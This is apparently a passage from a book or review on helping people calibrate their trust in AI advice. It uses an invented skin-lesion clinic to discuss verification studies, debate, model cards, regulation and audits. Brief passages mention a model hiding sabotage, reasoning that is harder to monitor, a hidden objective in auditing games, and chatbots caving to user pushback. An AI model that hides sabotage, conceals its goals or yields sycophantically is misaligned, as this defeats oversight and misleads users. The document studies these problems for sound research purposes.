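Rotating a photograph doesn't change whether the mole in it is a melanoma. If the model's answer had changed after the rotation, one of the two answers would have to be wrong, and the doctor would know this without a biopsy. The change after blurring is harder to interpret. The blur may have removed detail that any dermatologist would need, or made the picture unlike anything in the training data. In either case, the new answer is no reason to doubt the old one. But the original answer may also have depended on a tiny, irrelevant detail in the image, which would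 be a good reason to doubt it. The doctor can't tell from this session which explanation is right.

Getting the same answer from altered copies of a picture is weak evidence that the answer is right. Developers often train image models on rotated copies of each photograph, so a model may give the same wrong answer at every angle. If the classifier relies on surgical ink, the ink is still there after the doctor turns, brightens or blurs the picture.

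The clinic could find out how well these changes help identify wrong answers by repeating them on its 200 test photographs, whose diagnoses it knows. Suppose at least one of the three changes flips 18 of the 178 right answers and 11 of the 22 wrong ones. Then 11 of the 29 flipped answers are wrong (38%), compared with 11 of the 171 stable ones (6%). A flip would be a good reason to examine the lesion again, but half of the wrong answers would not flip. The doctors would also have to use the same changes every time, because someone who keeps editing a photograph will eventually get a different answer.

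### Looking for groups of errors

Other visual tools help people find patterns in a model's past mistakes. A typical one draws each test case as a dot, places similar cases close together and colours the mistakes. The user can select a cluster of dots and see its error rate. Suppose the clinic's test set includes 12 photographs of nails, and the classifier is wrong about six of them. Its error rate is then 50% for nails and about 9% for everything else, a difference the user couldn't see from the overall rate of 11%.

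Searching for patterns also produces false discoveries. If someone looks at 20 independent subgroups, and each has a 5% chance of looking unusually bad by luck alone, the chance that at least one will look that way is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The clinic should therefore collect new photographs of nails before it concludes that the classifier classifies them poorly. A participant in the survey by Chatzimparmpas and colleagues similarly worried that people who use visual tools to steer a model's training might "fish" for the results they want.

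Some tools accept typed questions, such as "How often is the model wrong about nails?" The software translates the question into a command, runs it on the test records and puts the result into a sentence, so the doctor doesn't have to learn a complicated display. But a language model could produce a plausible sentence without running anything, and the doctor might not notice. It would help if the software also showed the command and the number of cases behind the answer.

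People can question a language model directly. *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (Chiatti, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in which eight people tested models on questions about short videos. They felt that the choice of verb, such as "throwing" or "putting down", mattered, so some teams tried synonyms. The workshop was too small to show whether this helped them judge the answers. If rewording a question produces a contradictory answer, at least one of the answers is wrong, as with the turned photograph. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* includes such inconsistencies among the features of answers that affect how much people rely on them.

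Challenging an answer is a less reliable test, because a model may change its answer just because the user disagrees. If it abandons right answers as easily as wrong ones, the user can't tell from the change whether the first answer was wrong. One chatbot user surveyed in *Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) found it suspicious when the chatbot apologised and adopted their view without proper reasoning.

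### Teaching people where the model fails

If the clinic confirms that the classifier is bad at nails, it can warn its doctors before they start using it. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, by Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), covers how to choose examples for this kind of training. They assumed that a person facing a new case applies the lesson from similar cases they remember, and follows old habits if they remember none. Their algorithm picks the few examples that would improve decisions most if people think this way.

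They tested it with online workers who used a model's help to answer questions about passages of text. For each training example, the workers gave an answer, learned whether they and the model were right, saw what similar cases had in common and wrote down a lesson. The researchers had built the weaknesses into the model, so they could check whether the lessons were correct. About half of the workers correctly identified where the model failed, and these workers did better afterwards. They may have been more attentive to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show how much the lesson helped.

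In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people ready-made lessons on when to rely on a model. They first recorded how people performed with and without the model. An algorithm then looked for groups of similar cases in which people relied on the model too much or too little. A language model described each group by comparing the cases inside it with those outside. New participants studied these descriptions, with examples, before starting work. One task was to look for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, and the other was to answer exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model.

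| Who decided, and with what help | Right about traffic lights | Right about exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the model | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the model, after training | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the model and advice on when to use it | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the model, after training and with that advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

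Training significantly improved performance on the traffic light task, and trained participants did better on average than the model alone, which is rare in this field. But each group had only about 50 people, and the result was only just significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. Training made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because GPT-3.5's explanations often expressed uncertainty, so participants already had a warning. Advising participants in each case whether to use or ignore the model did not significantly help in either task.

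Any such training covers one version of a model. If a developer fixes the problem with nails but introduces one with scars, doctors trained on the old version will keep doubting answers involving nails and trusting those involving scars until the clinic retrains them.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

A doctor who knows a model's weaknesses may still accept its answers without thinking. *Cognitive forcing* means changing a procedure so that people have to think when they make a decision. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose.

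Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs on a task about food. Participants saw a photograph of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a similar-tasting replacement that had less. They made each choice from a list of about ten ingredients. A simulated AI recognised the main source of carbohydrate in 75% of the meals. In the other 25%, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was already low in carbohydrate.

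Some participants had no help. Others immediately saw the suggestion with an explanation of how much carbohydrate it would save and how similar the flavours were, and some of these also saw a confidence figure. In the forcing designs, participants had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted to see it. The analysis included 199 people, each of whom tried two randomly chosen designs.

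| Type of help | Chose the right ingredient to remove, all meals | Chose the right ingredient to remove, meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

With the forcing designs, people followed wrong suggestions about what to remove 48% of the time, compared with 64% when they saw the suggestion immediately. But they still did much worse on meals where the suggestion was wrong than people with no help. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better than waiting.

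People did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy was almost the same with and without it, so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. The published averages imply that accuracy on those meals fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Forcing therefore reduced over-reliance but caused some under-reliance, and whether it is worthwhile depends on which mistake is worse.

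The experiment gives mixed evidence for the claim, often made in later papers, that people dislike the designs that help them most. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But on average, participants did not rate the forcing designs significantly lower than immediate suggestions for trust or preference. They only rated them as significantly more complex.

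Buçinca and colleagues also compared people who enjoy mental effort with people who don't. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped both groups find the right ingredient to remove. But only those who enjoy effort became significantly better at the complete task, which included finding the best replacement. Forcing may fail in more serious decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) mentions an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations about the risk of violence in psychiatric patients. The designs were least effective for people who don't enjoy mental effort.

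### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested whether a second opinion helps people use a model's advice. Their participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. In the first experiment, 428 people saw the model's answer, and most of them also saw another person's judgment of every review. These participants accepted fewer wrong answers from the model but rejected more right ones, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They also took longer, and they were more confident when they were right. A second experiment with 516 people had similar results, whether the researchers said the second opinion came from a person or another AI.

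A hypothetical example shows why this can happen. Suppose the clinic's classifier is right about 90% of lesions and a colleague about 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree about 26 lesions in 100, and the classifier will be right about 18 of those. A doctor who sides with the colleague in every disagreement will correct eight of the classifier's mistakes but make 18 new ones. Agreement is more informative, because when the two agree, they are right 97% of the time. In practice that figure would be lower, since the same lesions tend to be hard for both.

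In a third experiment, Lu and colleagues let some of the 336 participants choose whether to ask for a second opinion. Compared with similar people who had no such option, those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only if the second opinion usually agreed with the model. People who choose to ask for help may differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

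### Explanations that make checking easier

Forcing people to think helps only if they can work out whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful for an individual decision only if it helps the person verify the answer, and that most explanations fail to improve decisions because they don't do this. They consider it much less important that an explanation accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

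Their main example is a maze. Suppose a program's answer is that there is a way out. Without an explanation, a person has to solve the maze to check this. If the program also draws the route, the person can follow it and see whether it crosses a wall. For many hard problems in computer science, a solution likewise takes very long to find but little time to check. However, a failed check may not show that the program's answer is wrong. If the route crosses a wall, that route is wrong, but there may still be another way out.

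How much an explanation helps someone check a model's answer also depends on the question. If a person has to decide which of three exits is closest, a drawing of the route to one exit doesn't help much, because one of the others may be closer. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

Highlighted text helps a reader check a model's answer if the text is enough to confirm the answer on its own. If a program gives Ulm as Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that states this in a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm the answer at once. If it labels a film review positive and highlights some praise, the reader still has to read the rest, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible. A saliency map for a lesion has the same weakness, because a doctor who sees that the model relied on the lesion still has to work out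 whether it is a melanoma.

A strange explanation can expose a mistake, but Fok and Weld think this is rarely enough. A model can give a plausible reason for a wrong answer, which gives no warning, or a bad reason for a correct answer, which a person may then reject. Even someone who avoids that error has to solve the problem from scratch.

Fok and Weld support the argument with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, people using the model with explanations did better than people or the model alone, and they judge that the explanations in all five allowed verification. In 21 others, the explanations did not allow verification and the combination was not better. In the remaining three, the combination was better, but people did just as well with only the model's answers and confidence. This pattern fits the theory closely. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed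 verification after the results were available, so a test designed in advance would be stronger evidence.

### When checking pays

Even an easy check costs something. A simple rule from decision theory is that checking an answer pays if

error rate × chance of catching an error × loss from an error > cost of checking.

Suppose the invented clinic's language model summarises patients' medication, and 5% of the summaries contain a serious error. A nurse who compares a summary with the full record catches 80% of these errors. An uncaught error costs $500 on average, and the comparison takes $15 of the nurse's time. The expected gain from checking a summary is 0.05 × 0.8 × $500 = $20, which is more than $15, so checking is worthwhile. If a better model makes serious errors in only 2% of summaries, the expected gain falls to $8, and checking is no longer worthwhile.

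| Error rate | Sensible policy | Errors in 1,000 summaries | Errors caught | Errors that reach patients | Cost of checks and uncaught errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Check every summary | 50 | 40 | 10 | $20,000 |
| 2% | Check none | 20 | 0 | 20 | $10,000 |

The better model halves the clinic's total cost, but twice as many errors reach patients. This can happen even if nobody is lazy or trusts the model too much. With these costs, checking the model's answers stops being worthwhile once its error rate falls below 3.75%, so a sensible person will stop checking them.

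The clinic could make checking worthwhile again by lowering its cost. If linking each item in the summary to the right line of the record cut the cost to $5, checking would pay even at a 2% error rate. A good confidence figure could also help the clinic choose which summaries to check. Suppose a tenth of the summaries have low confidence, and 11% of those contain errors, compared with 1% of the rest. The average error rate is still 2%, but checking a low-confidence summary gains $44, while checking any other gains only $4.

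The calculation can mislead in two ways. The nurse spends the time, but the patient suffers most of the harm, so a busy nurse may check less than the full loss would justify. Also, a clinic that never checks won't notice if the error rate rises from 2% to 5%. A clinic would be wise to check a random sample of summaries even when checking each one isn't worth the time.

### An experiment with mazes

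*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to the effort and benefit of checking an AI's answers. In five studies, 731 participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, any route it showed passed through a wall.

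The first study compared people who saw only the suggestion with people who also saw the route drawn on the maze. The drawing reduced over-reliance in large mazes of 50 by 50 squares. It made no clear difference in small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, or in medium ones, where the researchers had expected it to help. In the second study, some people got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). They accepted more wrong answers than people who saw the drawing, and about as many as people with no explanation in the first study. The two explanations contained the same information, but the list took much more work to check.

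A smaller exploratory study made the mistakes obvious by drawing the route in blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong answer. In the fourth study, each of 114 people worked under two bonuses, one cent and 50 cents per correct maze. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the bonus was higher. In the fifth study, people valued explanations more when the explanations were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder.

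These results are good evidence that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. But Vasconcelos and colleagues kept the error rate at 20%, so they didn't test what happens when errors are rare. The best evidence on rare errors is still the older finding that operators of highly reliable automation often miss its faults. Mazes also make explanations unusually easy to check, because anyone can recognise a wall and every wrong route in the experiment crossed one. A language model's explanation of a wrong diagnosis may contain no such obvious fault.

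### Linking claims to evidence

A language model's answer often contains dozens of claims, and checking them may require searching several long documents. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed to make this easier for scientists. The software splits the model's answer and the source papers into individual claims and matches them. It then flags claims in the answer that have no support in the papers, and important claims in the papers that the answer leaves out. The matching depends on models that also make mistakes. In one test, the software extracted 88% of the claims that human readers had marked.

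The researchers recruited scientists and engineers at NASA. Each participant edited two drafts of about 300 words that a language model had written about four papers on Mars exploration. For one draft, they had PaperTrail. For the other, they had ordinary links from the answer to passages in the papers. They had about 20 minutes per draft. The analysis measured reliance by how little of the draft they changed:

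reliance = 1 − (words added, removed or replaced / words in the longer version).

A person who changed nothing therefore scored 1.

| Average for 26 participants | Ordinary links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model, from 1 to 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability, from 1 to 7 | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell significantly with PaperTrail (*d* = 0.44), but reliance did not change significantly. Over half of the participants complained about lack of time. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". The software was also slow, and people found it cluttered. This fits the cost rule, because a warning makes an error seem more likely but doesn't make it quicker to correct.

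The study is less clear about whether people relied on the right things. Someone who checked a draft, found nothing wrong and left it alone would get the same score as someone who never read it. The lower trust may have been justified, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not test whether trust fell more for bad drafts than for good ones. With only 26 participants, the study could also have missed a modest change in behaviour.

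### Checking without distrust

People may check a model even when they trust it. Pyae surveyed 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots frequently, and about two thirds agreed that they double-checked a chatbot's information before acting on it. People who trusted chatbots more were no less likely to say this (correlation 0.01, 95% interval −0.15 to 0.17). One participant said, "I usually trust chatbot response when I provide all necessary data", but always checked anyway.

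Pyae argues that checking can be a routine, like proofreading, rather than a reaction to doubt. The survey is weak evidence of how people behave, because it had one question about trust and one about checking, and people may exaggerate how careful they are. After Pyae removed five people who had given the same answer to every question, the correlation between trust and checking was −0.12. That was not significant either, but people may still check slightly less as their trust rises.

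Even so, the argument supports a practical solution to the problem of rare errors, which is to make checks routine. A nurse who decides each time whether to check will stop checking as the model improves. A clinic can instead require a second look at every dose of a dangerous drug, whether or not the nurse has doubts, and the effort is justified because an error could do so much harm. Routine checks can also be selective. In the survey, 68% of participants said they always verified facts, compared with 37% for creative ideas. Software can discourage checking by making it seem unnecessary, as detailed uncertainty displays did in the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues.

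### Debate between two models

Some answers are too hard for a person to check, even with links to the evidence. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI models could help by debating each other. Each model defends a different answer and tries to expose flaws in the other's argument, and a human judge decides which model wins. The judge has to check only the steps that the models dispute, not the whole argument. The proposal assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one against a capable opponent.

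In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters chose the pixels. Early results with people were less encouraging. In 2022, Parrish and co-authors asked people questions about a long text they had not read in full, and showed them arguments for a right and a wrong answer. The arguments did not make people more accurate, but relevant extracts from the text did. Fok and Weld include such arguments among the explanations that don't allow verification.

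Later experiments allowed several rounds of argument and let debaters quote the text. Michael and co-authors ran one in 2023 with people as debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing from a single adviser. In 2024, Khan and co-authors used language models as debaters and software to confirm that their quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. These judges couldn't read the text themselves, so the debaters gave them new evidence. It is less certain that debate helps when the judge already has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning.

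In 2025, Rahman and co-authors studied disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate change instead of stories. People judged these claims more accurately after a debate between two models than after advice from one, though the benefit was smaller for people who were sceptical of mainstream science. Palod and colleagues tested a simpler form of debate in 2026, using arguments for and against an answer, but the results were inconclusive.

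A clinic could use a debate between two models to find out which parts of a difficult diagnosis to check. But if both models learned the same false fact about a drug, neither is likely to challenge it.

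## Documentation, disclosed limits and outside audits

Most of the people who depend on the invented clinic's classifier can't test it themselves. A patient doesn't use the software, and a doctor with a full waiting room has no time to try it on 200 old photographs. They have to rely on someone else's tests, usually those run by the company that sells the software, so trusting the model partly means trusting that company.

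Shen calls this *human-AI-human trust* and divides it into three problems. The developer has to decide how far to trust the model, the user has to decide the same thing, and the two have to decide whether to trust each other. In Shen's example, a developer believes a product is accurate and fair, and so sells it to make decisions with little human involvement. A user who has seen different evidence agrees about the accuracy but doubts the fairness. This user wants people to review more of the decisions, but the product doesn't allow that, so the user doesn't buy it.

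Publishing more evidence would settle some of these disagreements but not all, because people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, care about different tasks, or disagree about how bad a mistake would be. Even people who agree completely about the model may not trust whoever uses it. Shen compares this to nuclear weapons, where one country can be sure that another's weapons work and still worry about how it will use them. Similarly, a patient could accept that a classifier is accurate but suspect a clinic that is paid for each biopsy of setting the threshold too low.

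### Model cards, datasheets and system cards

Mitchell and co-authors proposed *model cards* in 2019. A model card is a short report that comes with a model and covers its version, intended uses, underlying data, test results and known problems. A *datasheet* is a similar report for a dataset. *Data-Centric Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2021) lists its contents as the reasons for creating the dataset, how it was made, what it contains, its recommended uses, and its distribution and maintenance.

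The value of an entry depends on whether the reader can act on it. The clinic's developer might supply a card with these entries.

| Entry in the invented card | What the clinic could do with it |
|---|---|
| One test photograph in five showed a melanoma | Recalculate the share of correct alerts for its own patients |
| The training data contained no photographs of nails | Send every nail lesion to a dermatologist |
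| The developer tested version 3.1 | Check which version it has installed |
| The network has 21 million adjustable numbers | Nothing |

AI laboratories publish much longer reports, called *system cards*, about their language models. These typically describe tests of whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks, obey harmful requests or deceive its users. Suppose the clinic is considering OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for its medication summaries. According to its recent system card, the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, which matters if a supervisor plans to search that reasoning for misbehaviour. If the clinic wants to let the model act on its own inside the records system, it is also relevant that the model broke safety restrictions less often in OpenAI's other tests.

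The finding that the model could sometimes hide sabotage matters to OpenAI and to regulators, but it would hardly affect how a nurse uses today's summary. The nurse needs to know how often the model makes serious errors when it summarises records like the clinic's, and no general report can provide that figure.

### Changes in trust and changes in decisions

Anik and Bunt rewrote datasheets as questions and answers for ordinary users. After interviewing 17 people about an early version, they removed the items on who created the dataset, who paid for it and who maintains it, which participants had understood but rated low on usefulness. Yet a reader needs these facts to judge the people behind a model. One machine learning expert also suggested leaving out the list of known issues because it might lead people to complain.

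In the main study, 27 people read about the training data of four imaginary systems. Two systems had fairly balanced data, and the other two had data with obvious faults, such as small samples and uneven numbers of men and women. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median rating was 31 for the systems with balanced data and 26.5 for those with faulty data, a significant difference. Experts and beginners gave similar ratings. Most participants said the content of the explanations affected their trust, but five said they trusted the systems more simply because somebody had provided an explanation.

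Trust fell when the data were faulty, which is encouraging. However, the faulty data always belonged to a system for bail decisions or facial expression recognition, and the balanced data to a system for university admissions or speaker recognition. People may trust a bail algorithm less whatever its data look like. There was also no comparison group without explanations, and participants rated the systems but never used them to make a decision.

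Drozdal, Dass and colleagues (2020), in *Trust in AutoML*, came closer to measuring a decision. They asked 20 students with machine learning experience whether they would put into real use any of four loan-approval models that software had built automatically. Each student saw a basic packet and a fuller one that added either charts of the data or a diagram of how the software had constructed new inputs. Trust ratings averaged 3.2 out of 5 for the basic packet and 4.1 for the fuller one. Three students said they would use a model after seeing the basic packet, and 16 said so after seeing the fuller one.

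The extra information had a large effect on what students said they would do, but the study can't show whether they were right to change their minds. The fuller packets had more charts and diagrams but no better models, and the researchers didn't include a bad model for the students to reject.

The same students sorted 27 kinds of information by importance for trust. They put accuracy measures first and ranked knowing how the software constructs new inputs 25th. Yet the diagram of that process seems to have raised their trust about as much as the data charts did. This may be a case of trust junk, although the comparison is weak because each group had ten students. They ranked knowing how the software had divided the data between training and testing 24th, which is worrying given the danger of leakage.

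A *certification label* sums up an examination of a model in one mark. In a 2023 survey of 302 people, Scharowski and co-authors found that labels increased trust in AI and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. Interviewees thought labels could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about performance. To learn whether labels do more than raise trust regardless of whether a model deserves it, researchers would have to compare deserved labels with undeserved ones.

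### How a company came to trust a model

Inside companies, people often settle such questions by talking to each other. *Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) draws on six months that one of the researchers spent working as a data scientist at a large American internet company. One team there had built two models to predict which customers of a subsidiary would cancel their subscriptions. About 30% of the customers that the better model flagged actually cancelled. A business analyst who had expected 80% or 90% said this had "shattered" his expectations.

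The data scientists then stopped emphasising the 30% and presented the results as a list of customers, starting with those most likely to leave. They also showed the analysts which facts about customers had influenced the models most. Within minutes, the analysts called the results useful. They hadn't inspected any customer accounts, and accuracy came up only once in the hour-long meeting. When the director of data science asked whether the results matched their intuition, one analyst replied, "Definitely! These are things we already focus on."

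One analyst noticed that a fact the business considered important was missing from the top ten. The project manager answered that the fact might have become less important because the company was already attending to it. With that argument, any list would have supported the model, because people could treat a list that matched the analysts' expectations as evidence that the model reflected the business, and any other list as a new discovery.

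The team may have been right to use the model, because 30% can be good enough. The subsidiary's technology chief said he would be very happy if the 2,700 customers his staff contacted each month included all 500 who were about to leave, even though those 500 would make up only 19% of the people contacted. He cared most about the share of departing customers that the model would find, which the 30% figure doesn't measure. With a written trust contract, the discussion would have focused on that share.

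### An experiment on disclosing limits

Developers can also tell users directly where a model is weak. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with a real skin-lesion classifier in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*. Their preregistered study recruited 418 people in the UK, chosen to be representative in sex, age and region. Each participant saw 15 photographs, each with a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the model, and a saliency map.

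The researchers randomly gave each participant one of five introductions. The first had no examples, the second had two confident predictions, the third had two unconfident predictions, and the fourth had one of each. The fifth also had one of each, and it showed that slightly turning, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the model's output for the same lesion.

The researchers also randomly assigned participants to one of five sets of 15 cases. Every set included a confident correct prediction, a confident incorrect one, and cases where the signals conflicted, such as a high melanoma score with low reliability. For each case, participants used scales from 0 to 100 to rate how much they trusted the prediction and how trustworthy it was, and to estimate its accuracy. The trust and trustworthiness ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them. The 10% of participants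 with the best accuracy estimates earned a £1.50 bonus.

| Introduction | Average trust rating, as estimated by the study's model |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Two unconfident predictions | 71 |
| One of each | 71 |
| One of each, and the model's limits | 73 |

The only significant difference in trust was that people who saw the model's limits, and so learned that small changes could upset it, trusted it more than people who saw no examples. Ventura and colleagues had predicted that disclosing limits would bring ratings closest to the model's real performance, and they consider this partly confirmed. They compared the ratings with six measures of performance, such as the model's accuracy on the cases a person had seen. The two groups differed in how close their trust ratings were to three of these measures and in how close their accuracy estimates were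 to four. A general questionnaire about trust in the system showed no such effect once the researchers had allowed for differences between participants.

The results do not clearly show that disclosing the limits caused this effect. People who saw the limits did not differ significantly from people who saw the same kinds of example without the limits. They did differ from people who saw no examples, so the examples, the extra information or an impression of honesty could explain the result. In the table, ratings tend to rise with the amount of information, whether favourable or not.

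The set of cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in the distance between trust ratings and real performance, and the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues think participants noticed how good the predictions were. But part of the 31% may come from how the distance is calculated. If everybody gave every prediction a rating of 70, people whose cases had an accuracy of 60% would be ten points off, and people whose cases had an accuracy of 75% would be five points off. The set of cases would then explain all the variation, even though nobody had noticed how good the predictions were. For the trust ratings themselves, the set of cases explained only 6.4% of the variation, and the introduction added 5.4%.

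Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they couldn't reliably estimate how it changed over time, so it may still have improved. An improvement would have been surprising, because participants weren't told the correct diagnoses and had to judge each prediction from the photograph and the scores.

In all five groups, the average trust rating was close to the model's accuracy on the cases participants had seen. As with Dr Blake, this doesn't show that they could tell right predictions from wrong ones. They also never had to decide what to do about a lesion. The study is therefore good evidence that an introduction makes only a small difference to ratings, but it can't show whether a warning prevents over-reliance.

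### Duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires the company that provides such a system to give users instructions that state its purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could make it dangerous and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

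None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A lesion classifier would normally be a medical device, so its developer would have until August 2028.

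A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A clinic could therefore buy a classifier in 2027 and use it for years without receiving the information that Article 13 requires. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The details may also change. The new regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit the duties on information and oversight where product law already gives equal protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which systems this covers. If a company turns another provider's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the company about the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless the provider has clearly specified that nobody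 may use the system in this way. A company that adapts a general chatbot for diagnosis could therefore have no right to this information.

### Rules in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical decision software as a device and exempts the rest. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that exempt software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The law doesn't exempt software that analyses medical images, so the invented clinic's photograph classifier would be a device. The invented points score could qualify for the exemption, because a doctor can see where every point comes from.

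According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that exempt software or its labelling state the software's intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how its developers built and validated it. A summary in the National Law Review adds the software's limitations to this list.

The FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026. Exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatment options, but the law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the FDA will now also accept a single recommendation if it is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The FDA also says that professionals may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation when time is critical. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA still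 hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical, and that the guidance doesn't cover tools for patients. The FDA will also consider the level of automation, according to another article in the National Law Review.

The exemption requires that professionals be able to review a recommendation, but not that they actually do so. The maze experiments suggest that many people won't review it if that takes much effort.

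Another US rule requires model cards for some software. ASTP/ONC, an office of the US health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Certification is voluntary, but Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that more than 96% of hospitals use certified systems. According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers who supply predictive tools as part of these systems must provide what the office calls an AI model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the card's contents, including the developer, funding source, revision dates, intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data. Users must be able to get this information in plain language.

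ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* proposes to "fully remove" this requirement, and it was still a proposal in August 2026. One of the office's reasons, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*, is that model cards have no demonstrated clinical utility. The other is the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

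The claim about utility has some support, since none of the studies described here found that documentation improved decisions. But these studies mostly measured the attitudes of individual users, and a model card may be more useful to a hospital that is deciding whether to adopt a model. For example, if a card had described how Epic defined sepsis for its first model, a hospital could have seen that the reported accuracy was for a different task. Researchers could test this by giving purchasing committees good and bad models, with and without cards, and counting how often they choose the good ones.

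### What makes an audit informative

Developers write most of these documents themselves and have a reason to leave out unfavorable findings. An outside audit can help, but only if the auditor would have rejected a bad model. Suppose 70% of the lesion classifiers on the market are good enough for the invented clinic, and two auditors examine them.

| Invented auditor | Good models approved | Bad models approved | Chance that an approved model is good |
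|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 92% |
| Lenient | 99% | 80% | 74% |

The lenient auditor's approval raises the clinic's confidence from 70% to only 74%, although this auditor almost never rejects a good model. The clinic should therefore ask how many models an auditor has rejected and why. A low number of rejections doesn't prove that the auditor is lenient, because developers with bad models may avoid audits.

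Independence makes an auditor more likely to reject a bad model. In the EU, organisations called notified bodies check many medical devices before sale, and the new regulation gives them the power to check AI requirements as well. Manufacturers usually choose and pay their notified body, which gives it a reason to be lenient, although governments can withdraw its authorisation. For the systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office can appoint independent auditors, who don't depend on the developer for their next contract. The regulation also allows the Office to order companies to give access and explanations, and to fine them for misleading answers. But a financially independent auditor can still share the developer's blind spots, as when a laboratory's own models help to evaluate a new model from the same family.

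An auditor's access determines which faults they could find. Shen points out that someone who uses a model through a website that limits requests may never try the rare cases on which it fails. Unlimited use would solve that problem, but to check whether test cases leaked into the training data, an auditor also has to see that data. In Anthropic's auditing games, auditors who didn't have the training data usually failed to find the model's hidden objective.

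The scope of an audit should match what the buyer is trusting the model to do. For example, a certificate that a classifier stores photographs securely is no evidence that it recognises melanomas, and an audit of its accuracy on light skin is weak evidence of its accuracy on dark skin.

An audit also covers one version of a model at one point in time. If the developer has since retrained the model, the audit is only indirect evidence about the new version, as with the upgraded mammography software. Conversely, a hospital that still uses Epic's first sepsis model should not trust it because of a favourable report on the second. The clinic should check that the version number and alert threshold in the audit report match those of its own software.

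The clinic can also check part of the audit with its own test. Suppose the report gives the classifier a sensitivity of 95%, but the classifier finds only 34 of the 40 melanomas in the clinic's test. If the sensitivity for the clinic's patients were really 95%, a result this bad or worse would happen only about 1.4% of the time. The clinic would have good reason to ask about the difference before relying on the report. The auditor may have made a mistake, or may have tested a different version of the classifier or used a different camera or group of patients.

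## Measuring whether people trust the right predictions

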